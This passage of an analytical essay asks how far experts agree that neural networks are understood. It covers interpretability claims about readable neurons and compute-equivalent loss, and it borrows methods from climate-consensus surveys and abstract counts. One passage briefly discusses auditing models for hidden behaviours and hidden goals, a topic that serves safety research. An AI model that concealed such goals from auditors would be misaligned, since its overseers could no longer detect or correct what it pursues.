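MIT Technology Review collected replies from specialists in an article of 19 October, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Hilton offered his 0.01% figure and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

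In a discussion paper a year earlier, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called interpretability one of his favourite research areas and argued that networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, since people built them. He also wrote that he could not yet point to a case in which interpretability had made AI safer. Nanda's team had already given up on ambitious reverse engineering in favour of whatever helps with particular safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Such a team may see readable neurons as one more tool. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms and now favours work likely to help with safety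 within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These changes in priorities do not show that either team thinks full understanding is impossible.

Cammarata's 90% roughly corresponds to statement B. It is the share of all poles that have one recognisable theme, judged by whether a short description fits the strong activations. It differs from B because Qwen3-32B is not a frontier model and a description can fit without being accurate. Hilton's claim is closer to D. The "inner workings" of a model include the connections between neurons and everything the neurons do together, and a label for each neuron leaves most of that unexplained.

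A rough calculation shows how much difference this can make. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights and, by inneratom-ai's figures, about 1.3 million neurons, or roughly 20,000 weights per neuron. Suppose researchers had labelled 90% of the neurons, and had also traced a thousand separate circuits of a thousand connections each and confirmed every one by intervention. The circuit results would strongly support statement C, but the researchers would have explained only a million of the 27 billion weights, or about 0.004%.

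Counting weights is crude because many of them matter very little. But a single explanation can receive both percentages even when everyone agrees on what it has to account for. Researchers often score an explanation by substituting it for part of the network and measuring the loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected to the usual way of reporting the result because the last small reductions in loss take by far the most computing power. He estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at one layer left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

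A hypothetical model has a loss of 2, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, a program that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 12. If researchers replaced the entire model with their explanation of it and got a loss of 3, the explanation would have recovered 9 of the 10 points between the program's loss and the model's, or 90%.

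The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to their own training runs in 2022, makes it possible to put the same result in terms of compute. For a model trained efficiently with an amount of compute C, it gives a loss of roughly

L = 1.69 + kC^(−0.154),

where k is a constant and 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The real model is 0.31 above this floor and the explanation is 1.31 above it. The compute needed to train a model only as good as the explanation, as a fraction of the compute behind the real one, is therefore

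(0.31 / 1.31)^(1/0.154) ≈ 0.00009,

or about 0.009%. So the explanation captures 90% of the model on one scale and less than 0.01% on the other. The second figure is very sensitive to the curve, and Nanda, who broadly agreed with Bushnaq, warned that the right curve for a given model is hard to find. Cammarata didn't get his 90% this way, and Hilton may have had something else in mind. Still, two people could quote these numbers at each other without disagreeing about a single experiment.

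The enthusiasts were hoping for something beyond both B and D. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the excitement to a hope that people who can see how models think will be able to find out why AI agents go wrong and stop it. That would take E and perhaps F. The most relevant evidence is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), where neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The method compares each neuron with the same neuron before that training, but somebody looking for a hidden goal in a frontier model may have no earlier version without the goal to compare. Establishing that a model has no hidden behaviours would also take much more than finding one that exists. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat a keyword search but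 usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### An experiment both sides could bet on

Cammarata and Hilton could test whether they disagree about more than wording by both predicting the result of the same experiment. Tigges and colleagues measured how well a description can stand in for a neuron. The natural extension is to replace all the neurons in many layers with descriptions at once and report the resulting loss as equivalent compute. Errors in one layer would feed into the next, so descriptions that captured only the gist of each neuron would probably ruin the model's performance.

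If both men expected the model to lose most of its ability, they would agree about the facts and disagree only about what "understand" means. If Cammarata expected it to keep most of its ability and Hilton did not, they would disagree about the facts, and the experiment would do much to settle the dispute. The labelling study of the 90% claim that inneratom-ai have announced will be useful for B, but Hilton could accept any result without changing his figure.

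The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mostly for situations nobody foresaw, and suggests trying it on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on puzzles with invented rules that the model has to pick up as it reads. testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. This is a good standard because anyone who sees "The capital of Colorado is" can predict the next word without knowing anything about neurons. An explanation that met it on strange text would be evidence for E.

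### What the reaction revealed about agreement

Social media posts that week could easily have given the impression that experts had changed their minds. Landymore reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Another commenter joked that even Eliezer Yudkowsky would have to lower his estimate of the chance of doom. Someone who read only *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article might have concluded the opposite, since all three outside experts it names played the essay down.

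Neither group is useful for estimating what share of researchers hold a view. People post about an essay when it excites or annoys them, and a researcher who came to think neurons were somewhat more readable than she had assumed had little reason to say so publicly. Journalists covering a bold claim look for critics, so quoting three in one article is mostly a sign of careful reporting.

The reactions also came too early. The essay appeared around 15 October, and all of this praise and criticism had been reported by the 19th. That was three weeks before the companion paper appeared and more than five weeks before anyone outside Goodfire published a test of the essay's claims on other models. The people in those stories were judging a 26,000-word essay that some of them had presumably skimmed. When inneratom-ai's results for 23 models went up on the forum LessWrong, they drew hardly any response.

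People were also reacting to different propositions. Someone who calls the essay historic may believe B or may be hoping for F. In *Media Monitor*'s report, none of the three critics said that most neurons are unreadable. A tally of the essay's supporters and opponents would put Nanda and Altman on opposite sides, even though they might give the same answer about B.

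## Who counts as an expert and what counts as consensus

Sam Altman praised Cammarata's essay, while Neel Nanda and Chris Potts played it down. Anyone measuring expert opinion about neurons would have to decide, before seeing the answers, which of these people to ask.

### What each group knows and what it stands to gain

At least six groups have some claim to be the experts.

| Group | What its members know best | What they stand to gain |
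|---|---|---|
| Authors at machine-learning conferences | How to design and train networks, though many have never tried to explain one | Little from either answer, but a law that demanded explanations would make their work harder |
| Interpretability researchers | Which methods work, and which ones failed without anyone publishing the failure | Jobs and grants that depend on the field's promise |
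| Staff of AI laboratories | Frontier models, and unpublished results about them | Pay and shares from companies that could profit from either answer |
| Learning theorists, who study mathematically why training works | Which general guarantees exist | Standing, if people decide that taking models apart is not enough |
| Neuroscientists | How standard methods can mislead on complicated systems | Little, apart from new uses for their own methods |
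| Philosophers of science | What would count as explaining something | A good problem to write about, for as long as networks stay opaque |

Who counts as an expert depends on the statement. Any conference author can confirm statement A. Judging statement C requires being able to tell when a researcher has pushed a feature so hard that the result means little, and most conference authors have had no reason to learn this. For example, inneratom-ai noticed that Goodfire's count of neurons was incomplete, which few people outside interpretability would have caught.

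Interpretability researchers know the most about B to F, but their careers also depend on the answer. It suits them to say that the problem is important and unsolved, but that they are starting to make progress. An honest researcher might well believe that too, so a survey in which 90% of them said so would be hard to interpret. Statements that go against a researcher's interest are easier to weigh. For example, Potts admitted that he knew of no case in which interpretability had made AI safer, and it's difficult to see what he gained by saying so.

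One response is to ask a much wider group. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues argue in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that people have used the notion of a "true expert" to exclude important voices, and that small groups of specialists are prone to echo chambers. In 2023 they asked scientists in five broad fields whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, including 93.5% of the physicists. But while every physicist had heard of the virus, hardly any have an opinion on how many functions a typical neuron in a neural network has, and those who answered anyway would be guessing or repeating a headline.

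The team also left out industry scientists, because they seldom have public email addresses or standard job titles. In interpretability, this rule would exclude Nanda, Cammarata and everyone at Anthropic.

### How the climate figure moves

Surveys of Earth scientists show how much the definition of an expert can matter. Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman published one in 2009, with 3,146 replies to 10,257 invitations. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) reports that Doran and others repeated the survey ten years later and received 2,780 replies to 10,929 invitations. Louisiana State University's account of the work, *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, gives the later figures for particular subfields.

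| Group | Share agreeing, 2009 survey | Share agreeing, 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 82% of about 3,100 | 91.1% of 2,548 |
| Economic geologists | 47% (48 of 103) | 84.1% |
| Meteorologists | 64% (23 of 36) | 91% |
| Publishing climate specialists | 97.4% (75 of 77) | 98.7% of 153 |
| Specialists with 20 or more climate papers in five years | no figure | 100% |

In the 2009 survey, specialists were people who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. In 2019 the team checked the publication records of people who called themselves climate experts. The question also became stricter, so softer wording can't explain the rise. The 2009 survey asked whether human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing temperatures, and the later one asked whether the Earth was warming *mostly* because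 of human activity.

Both 82% and 97% are accurate figures from the 2009 survey. The 97% figure, which became famous, describes the opinions of 77 people, about one in forty respondents.

John Cook, who worked on the second survey, was especially interested in the economic geologists, some of whom work for fossil fuel companies. In Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, he takes their shift as a sign that people can accept a finding that threatens their salaries once the evidence is strong enough. Neither survey followed individuals, so some of the shift may come from older geologists retiring. The shift is still a reason not to dismiss a group's opinion just because its members have something to lose.

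The definition of an expert must not depend on the opinion being measured. The economist Richard Tol reported consensus figures from 7% to 100% in published climate surveys, and the 7% came from a subgroup that researchers had identified as unconvinced. A survey on neural networks would make the same mistake if it recruited its experts from the signatories of a letter calling AI a black box.

In climate science, agreement rises with expertise. This may be because studying the climate persuades people, or because unpersuaded people leave the field or never enter it. For interpretability, the relationship would probably differ between statements. Agreement with C should rise with expertise, because people have to know the experiments to be impressed by them. Agreement with D should fall or stay the same, because specialists know how much the best explanations leave out. The October reactions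 suggest that agreement with B may fall with expertise, since Altman and social media users were more enthusiastic than the specialists. But only a few specialists commented, and Cammarata is a specialist too.

If specialists turned out to be the most doubtful, a critic could say that their work depends on the problem staying open. People who have left interpretability for other work would be a useful comparison, since they know the methods and no longer depend on them. But some will have left out of disappointment, which would bias them in the other direction.

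### How much agreement is enough

Suppose that 70% of the chosen population agrees with B. That clear majority is a reason to think B is more likely true than false, but the other 30% of the experts have looked at the same evidence and disagree.

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) sets a far higher threshold. He argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a "scientific fact". By his account, no claim that met these conditions has been overturned. *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, also by Vickers, gives continental drift as an example. Geologists agreed on it before instruments could detect the continents moving, and later measurements confirmed it.

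Alai points out in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that true and lasting claims may fall short of 95% agreement, and that the percentage depends on whom one counts as competent. He also worries that scientists could reach 95% by following one another, in which case the good record so far would be a poor guide to the future. He therefore suggests asking whether the agreement rests on risky predictions that came true. For example, two astronomers predicted Neptune's position to within one degree, and Alai estimates that a false theory had about a 1 in 180 chance of doing so. In interpretability, the equivalent would be to inspect a model's internals and correctly predict some surprising behaviour, which is what statement E is about.

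The 95% threshold is also hard to apply to survey results. The statement that a virus causes COVID-19 got only 93.2% agreement, so it would fail if the threshold were read literally. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, just 78% agreed. Vickers and colleagues then asked scientists there about a Spanish sentence that said scientific evidence "shows us" the virus is the cause and left out the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", and 142 of 143 agreed. The score also depends on whether neutral answers are dropped and whether strong opinions count double, so one set of replies has four possible scores.

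They suggest comparing each result with the level of agreement on a settled claim in the same kind of survey. For neural networks, Statement A could be that claim. If 94% of respondents agreed that developers know the architecture and training procedure, 93% agreement that F is false would be about as high as anyone could expect.

Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, goes further than Vickers and says that any dissent among experts rules out a consensus. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, replies that there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists still deny it. The arithmetic supports him. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all of them believe it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

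The absence of published dissent is a poor measure of consensus in a young field, because often nobody has checked the claims yet. In early November, someone searching for papers that refuted Cammarata's essay would have found little, because inneratom-ai had not yet published its tests.

### Agreeing that nobody knows

A poll on statement D could find experts evenly split between true and false, nearly all saying they can't tell, or nearly all saying it is false. A newspaper could report any of these results under the headline "Experts unsure how AI works," but only the first shows disagreement. In the second, experts agree that the question is open, and in the third they agree that researchers cannot yet account for most of what a frontier model computes.

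This last sort of agreement is agreement on ignorance, and in one respect it deserves more trust than agreement on a finding. Researchers are less likely to all be wrong about whether they have a working method for establishing F than doctors are to all be wrong about what causes a disease. Anyone who had such a method would usually know. But the population must include everyone who might have one. A single laboratory with a good unpublished method would make "nobody can do this" false, however many experts elsewhere believed it, whereas one dissenter barely weakens the claim that HIV causes AIDS.

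Agreement that something is unknown also goes out of date quickly. In 1950 biologists would have agreed that nobody knew the structure of DNA, and they would have been right until 1953. Vickers's record of claims that were never overturned gives no reason to expect such agreement to last, because research aims to overturn claims of ignorance. A statement that "experts agree nobody understands neural networks" needs a date even more than most statements of consensus.

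Expert consensus on how well networks are understood is also weak evidence about the networks themselves. Experts might all agree that nobody can rule out a dangerous goal in a given model, even though the model could be harmless.

### From agreement to truth

People who cite a consensus usually want to conclude that the experts are right. Miller tries to say when an outsider may draw that conclusion without examining the claim directly. His argument goes roughly like this:

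1. Experts very widely agree on a claim.
2. They mean the same thing by it and share standards of evidence, which he calls *social calibration*.
3. Varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim, which he calls *apparent consilience of evidence*.
4. The experts who agree are socially diverse, for instance in background, employer and financial interests.
5. When all this is so, shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, better than luck, a common bias or a decision to present a united front.
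6. The best explanation is probably true, so the claim is probably at least roughly true.

Apparent agreement may hide a dispute. In 1956, leading American geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements among them about safe levels. Miller takes this example from the historian John Beatty, who found that they did so because they feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject and because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. Employees of an AI company might have similar reasons to keep a disagreement private.

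Experts may also agree on a wording without agreeing on what it means. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, delegates accepted a text full of terms such as "reproductive rights" that each side could interpret in its own way. The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks polls always carry this risk, because pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way. He wants experts to share a full interpretation of a theory before anyone speaks of consensus. Miller thinks this standard is too strict. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they use the same mathematics and accept the same calculations. Interpretability researchers have much less in common. Che and Li would discount steering results that other researchers accept, and Cammarata counted a neuron's functions differently from Shone and Dunlap.

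Varied evidence matters because agreement is weak evidence when everyone relies on one source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a guru with blindly loyal followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Miller requires only that the evidence *seem* to converge, since scientists have several ways of weighing different kinds of evidence and the results can conflict. But an outsider who can tell whether the evidence converges has already done much of the experts' work and may hardly need the consensus. Miller makes a similar complaint about the historian Naomi Oreskes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Oreskes trusts the climate consensus because the theory behind it has the marks of good science, so, Miller argues, the number of scientists who accept it adds nothing.

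Miller argues for social diversity with a thought experiment. Suppose several kinds of study all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and you then learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The studies look as good as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for their agreement. Jacob Stegenga thinks that stricter methods for assessing evidence could serve the same purpose as social diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to hold everyone to a common standard. He may be right where strict methods exist, but interpretability researchers are still developing them, so for now it matters a good deal who paid for a result.

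The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that unrelated biases can also happen to favour the same answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 paper had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in so much acid, and drug companies earned more from years of antacids than they would have from one course of antibiotics. These influences were largely unrelated, and they all favoured the wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

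Miller accepts Solomon's point, so he doesn't rely on social diversity alone, and he concedes that his test can fail. He could add that the ulcer consensus never passed the test, because doctors were ignoring evidence for a bacterial cause, though an outsider in 1970 would have had trouble finding that out.

In a passage quoted by the blog Vridar (2025), Tucker says that when only a handful of experts are competent to judge a question, they may well have knowledge, but their consensus "cannot function as an indicator of knowledge". Outsiders then have to follow the reasoning themselves. On some questions about frontier models, only a handful of people may have seen the relevant results.

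### How many independent opinions there are

The idea that a crowd of experts is more reliable than one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each of 101 experts has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With three experts, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. Miller notes that it is often unclear whether real experts are independent, or even whether each is more likely to be right than wrong.

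For numerical estimates, one can work out what a lack of independence costs. Suppose n experts each estimate the share of neurons that have one main job. Their errors average out to zero and have variance σ², and the average correlation between two experts' errors is r. The variance of the experts' average is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of m experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

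m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 experts and r = 0.3, this comes to 100/30.7, so the 100 experts count as about 3.3 independent ones. Recruiting more hardly helps because m can never exceed 1/r. A million experts with the same correlation would still count as about 3.3. If r were 0.1, the original 100 would count as about 9.

The r in this formula is the correlation between experts' errors. The level of agreement does not show how large r is, because experts who have each measured something carefully by their own methods will also agree.

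Interpretability researchers can come to share errors in many ways. Many of them study the same few families of open models with similar tools, and those who learned from the same mentors have probably picked up the same habits. For example, if Cammarata is right that he and Olah misread the car circuit, some of the agreement about superposition in a poll taken in 2024 would have come from many researchers relying on that same misreading.

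In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 25 come from each of four laboratories or training programmes. Their errors correlate at 0.6 within a group and 0.1 between groups. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.22, so the 100 researchers count as 4.4 independent ones. Adding 20 people from the same four groups leaves the figure at 4.4. Adding 20 neuroscientists and learning theorists instead, whose errors correlate at 0.1 with one another's and everyone else's, raises it to 5.2.

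This assumes the newcomers are as accurate as the insiders, which they probably aren't. But their typical error would have to be nearly twice the insiders' before adding 20 more insiders became the better choice. So there is a case for including neuroscientists and theorists even on questions that interpretability researchers understand better, provided the newcomers know enough to form their own opinions.

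Researchers could estimate the real correlations by asking experts to predict the results of experiments that are about to finish, then checking whether people from the same laboratory err in the same direction. In the meantime, a simpler option is to ask survey respondents where they trained and who pays them, and to publish the level of agreement within each group. If 90% of the field accepted B, readers could then see whether nearly all of those people had learned the subject in the same two places.

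## Counting positions in published papers

A team can measure consensus by reading published papers and counting those that support a proposition. The team doesn't have to persuade busy researchers to answer a questionnaire, and anyone who doubts the result can read the papers again. But the count depends on many small decisions about which papers to include and how to classify them, and a long argument over climate papers shows how much those decisions matter.

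### How a count works

The fullest version of the method has seven steps:

1. The team states a proposition, such as "humans are causing global warming", and chooses a database and search terms.
2. It takes all the abstracts that the search finds, or a random sample of them, and removes those that are off topic.
3. It defines the possible positions, from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection, and gives an example of each.
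4. Two raters code each abstract separately. They see the title and abstract but not the authors, journal or date.
5. The team measures how often the two raters agreed.
6. The raters reconsider the abstracts they disagreed about, and a third person settles any disputes that remain.
7. The team asks authors to rate their own papers on the same scale.

The fifth step needs more than a percentage, because raters can agree by luck. Suppose two raters don't read the abstracts at all and each mark a random nine in ten as "no position" and the rest as "endorses". They will still agree on 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

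κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of abstracts on which the raters agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

### Three counts of climate papers

Naomi Oreskes published the earliest of the three main climate counts in 2004. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and several scientific societies had stated that human activity was warming the planet, and she wanted to know whether such joint statements hid dissent. She read 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and found none that rejected the consensus. She counted 75% as accepting it, including papers on the effects of climate change and on ways to limit it. She counted the other 25%, which were about methods or ancient climates, as taking no position. The journal *Science* first printed her search term as "climate change",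 and an *Erratum* (2005) corrected it to "global climate change", which finds far fewer papers.

Nine years later, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) published a much larger study, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. They searched papers from 1991 to 2011 for "global climate change" or "global warming" and found 12,465. They removed 521 that had no abstract, were not about climate or had not been peer reviewed, which left 11,944. Among 894 papers that closely matched Oreskes's set, they also found no rejections, but they counted only 28% as endorsements. Oreskes got 75% because she assumed that anyone who studies the effects of warming accepts its cause, while Cook's raters looked for some sign of this in the abstract.

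In a later reply to a critic, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues gave the number of abstracts at every level of the scale (*Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, 2014).

| Position on whether humans are causing global warming | Abstracts | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement, with humans as the main cause | 64 | 0.5% |
| Explicit endorsement, without saying how much | 922 | 7.7% |
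| Implicit endorsement | 2,910 | 24.4% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% |
| Cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% |
| Implicit rejection | 54 | 0.5% |
| Explicit rejection, without saying how much | 15 | 0.1% |
| Explicit rejection, with humans causing less than half | 9 | 0.1% |

The first three rows add up to 3,896 endorsements and the last three to 78 rejections. With the 40 uncertain abstracts, this makes 4,014 that took a position. The famous figure is

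3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1%.

Those 4,014 abstracts were 33.6% of the total, so the endorsements were 97.1% of 33.6%, or 32.6%, of all the abstracts. Someone who says that 97% of climate papers endorse the consensus has left out two-thirds of the papers, and someone who says that only a third endorse it has counted silence as doubt. (That the figure matches the 97.4% of specialists in the 2009 survey of Earth scientists is partly luck, since the two studies counted different things.)

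The "uncertain" row is an estimate. After the main rating, the team re-read 1,000 of the 7,970 abstracts it had first marked as taking no position. It found five whose authors called the cause uncertain, and scaled this up to 40. Without that row, the result would be 98.0%. Because five is a small count, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 (a consensus of 97.7%) to 93 (95.8%).

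Twelve volunteers did nearly all the rating. The two raters of an abstract disagreed about its position 33% of the time at first and 16% after reconsidering. If each rater used the seven levels about as often as they appear in the final results, chance alone would have produced 51% agreement, so the initial kappa was only about 0.33. This agreement is poor for a study that rests on fine distinctions. The disagreement affects the 97% figure less than one might expect, because most disputes were over whether an abstract endorsed the consensus or took no position, and very few involved rejection.

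The authors' ratings of their own work are a better check. The team emailed 8,547 authors, and 1,200 replied. Their ratings covered 2,142 papers:

| | Team's rating of the abstract | Authors' rating of the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 | 1,342 |
| No position or undecided | 1,339 | 761 |
| Rejects | 12 | 39 |

When authors rated their own papers, 97.2% of the papers with a position endorsed the consensus. More than half of the papers whose abstracts had seemed to take no position endorsed it. The number of rejections more than tripled, so reading only the abstracts had missed dissent as well as agreement. Only 14% of the authors replied, and those who disliked the project may have been less likely to do so.

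The third count covered papers up to 2020. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 and removed 282 that were not about climate science. They found four rejections among the remaining 2,718 and reported a consensus of 99.85%, counting the 1,869 papers with no position as agreeing. Excluding those papers, as Cook did, gives 845 out of 849, or 99.5%.

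The familiar comparison between 97% and "more than 99%" therefore uses two different counting rules. Under Lynas's rule, Cook's abstracts would already have shown 99.3% agreement. Agreement rose under either rule, but by less than this comparison suggests.

Lynas and colleagues also searched for dissenting papers. They ranked all 88,125 papers using words, such as "cosmic" and "rays", that were unusually common in those Cook's team had marked as rejections. Among the top 1,000 they found 28 sceptical papers, 16 of them in the first 100. This is a good way to study a rare opinion, since they had found only four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000.

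### Tol's objections

In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, the economist Tol (2014) criticized nearly every step of Cook's study. He had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause of global warming, but he argued that the study had failed to show this.

Tol first criticized the sample, noting that dropping the word "global" from "global climate change" raised the number of papers to 53,359. Cook's search had therefore missed three-quarters of the papers and 33 of the 50 most cited. Cook's team answered in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)* that "climate change" often refers to one region, and that Tol had no evidence that a different search would change the result. Tol himself concluded that the direction of any bias was unknown.

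Cook's search terms would have missed most papers of every kind, including most of the sceptical papers that Lynas's study found. This is roughly what one would expect if the terms were no more likely to miss sceptical papers than others, so it doesn't support Tol's objection. Tol is right that the 97% describes papers containing two particular phrases, but nobody has shown that this made the figure too high.

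Tol's best-known number, a corrected consensus of 91%, is wrong. He estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still errors. When raters had reconsidered their disputed abstracts, the scores had moved on average towards rejection, so he applied the same average shift to the remaining errors at every level of the rating scale. His method assumed about 534 errors among the 7,970 abstracts first marked as taking no position, and turned 55% of these, or 293, into rejections. This was the main reason that the total number of rejections rose from 78 to 379, though Tol did not identify any of the additional papers. When raters reconsidered abstracts of this kind and changed their ratings, about 2% became rejections and 98% became endorsements. Using those rates, Cook and colleagues calculated a consensus of 97.2%.

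Tol's criticism of the ratings themselves is stronger. He calculated a kappa of only 0.10 between the raters' scores for abstracts and the authors' scores for the same papers, and 63% of the scores differed. The team replied, correctly, that an abstract is different from a whole paper, but this means that an abstract is a poor guide to any particular paper. The 97% figure held up because most of the mismatches were between endorsement and no position, but a count of a more evenly divided field could not rely on that.

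He was also right, I think most readers would agree, that many of the papers were about something else.

A paper on carbon taxes may assume that humans are warming the planet, but its author is an expert on taxes. Tol put papers on the effects of climate change and on reducing emissions into one group. Among those with a position, he found 99.4% agreement, or 98.6% if only explicit statements counted. In a second group, papers on methods and ancient climates, which are closer to the question of causes, agreement was still 92.8%, or 94.4% if only explicit statements counted. Cook's team replied that people who study the effects of warming generally accept that humans are causing it. That is a reason to count them as agreeing, but their agreement isn't independent evidence, since most of them rely on the same specialists. Tol's claim that up to 10% of relevant papers reject the consensus assumes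 that raters misjudged the second group in the same proportion as the first, and he said himself that these results needed careful interpretation.

The argument over papers that state no position continued for years. According to Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus on consensus*, Tol at one point treated abstracts with no position as failing to endorse the consensus. They replied that this method would imply there is no consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists seldom bother to state that continents move. Lynas and colleagues instead counted papers with no position as agreeing, and a critique reproduced in *Riesame del consenso sul cambiamento climatico* (2023) calls their 99% an upper limit for this reason. Authors who state no position may agree or may be indifferent, and one needs outside information, such as their own ratings, to tell which. Cook's rule of leaving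 these papers out seems the most defensible, provided that whoever quotes the result also says how many there were.

The last objections concerned the raters, who were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against the climate consensus. Some of them had discussed example abstracts in a private forum. Cook's team acknowledged in the original paper that the raters' own views might have influenced their ratings. It later refused to release data that would identify individual raters, because it had promised them anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether one rater was more generous than another. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), also by Tol, repeated this complaint but added that resolving it would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus". The team could have avoided the problem by publishing ratings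 under code numbers and recruiting some raters who doubted the consensus.

### A count for interpretability

A team repeating this work for neural networks would have trouble with the first step, finding the relevant papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had two problems, which they call *exclusion* and *broadness*, when they searched for work on mechanistic interpretability. Exclusion means that a search misses relevant papers that don't use the term. For example, researchers were training simple classifiers to read information from a network's activations long before anyone called this mechanistic. Broadness means that a search picks up papers from other fields, where "mechanistic" has an older meaning. In the medical database PubMed, most of the results were about medicine. Adding "neural networks" to the search term removed too many relevant papers, so they added "machine learning" instead.

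A better search would use the names of techniques, such as "sparse autoencoder", "circuit discovery" and "activation patching" (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes). The team should also include reports posted on laboratories' websites and research forums if they describe an experiment on a trained network. Cammarata's essay and inneratom-ai's tests of its claims would both qualify, though neither appeared in a journal.

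To estimate how many works the search still misses, the team could compare its results with the works cited in reviews such as Sharkey and colleagues'. Suppose the search finds 600 relevant works, the reviews cite 300, and 120 appear in both. The search has then found 40% of the relevant works cited in the reviews. If it found the same share of all relevant works, there would be about 600/0.4 = 1,500 in total. The real number is probably higher, since obscure forum posts are likely to be missing from both the search results and the reviews.

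Raters would then code each abstract on four separate questions, one for each of statements B to E.

| Statement | Counts as support | Counts as opposition |
|---|---|---|
| B: most units or features have accurate descriptions | Descriptions of most units or features in a frontier model pass a test on new text | Such descriptions fail for most of them |
| C: some behaviours have a confirmed mechanism | The authors name a mechanism and confirm it by intervention | The authors give grounds for thinking that supposed confirmations in general are unsound |
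| D: researchers can account for most of the computation | An account reproduces most of a frontier model's computation, by a stated measure | The best available account falls well short on such a measure |
| E: internals predict behaviour in untested situations | Forecasts from internals beat forecasts from outputs alone in new situations | They do no better |

Everything else counts as no position. Raters would also record the experiment's date and the model's size. They would ignore remarks that only introduce the subject.

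Here are three invented abstracts to try it on.

> *Verbs.* Large language models remain black boxes. We identify 14 neurons that a model with two billion weights uses to match verbs to subjects. Silencing them removes the ability. Copying their activations from a plural sentence into a singular one makes the model write a plural verb in 94% of cases.

> *Descriptions.* Safe AI requires understanding its internals. We described 10,000 randomly chosen features of a frontier model and tested the descriptions on new text. They accurately predicted the activity of 31% of the features.

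> *Errors.* We forecast a frontier model's mistakes from its activations. In three subjects that nobody had tested the model on, our forecasts were right 81% of the time, compared with 74% for forecasts based on its answers alone. This is a step towards transparent AI.

Two raters might code them as follows, with the first rater's code before the slash where they differ.

| Abstract | B | C | D | E |
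|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | None | Support | None | None |
| Descriptions | Opposition | None | None / Opposition | None |
| Errors | None | None | None | Support / None |

The second rater reasoned that if researchers cannot describe most of a model's features, they cannot account for most of its computation. The third person sides with the first rater because the authors didn't measure this, though it may be true. The raters also disagreed about whether a new school subject is a new situation. The third person again chooses the first rater's code, because the coding sheet's only requirement is that nobody has tested the situation, and notes that the test was easy.

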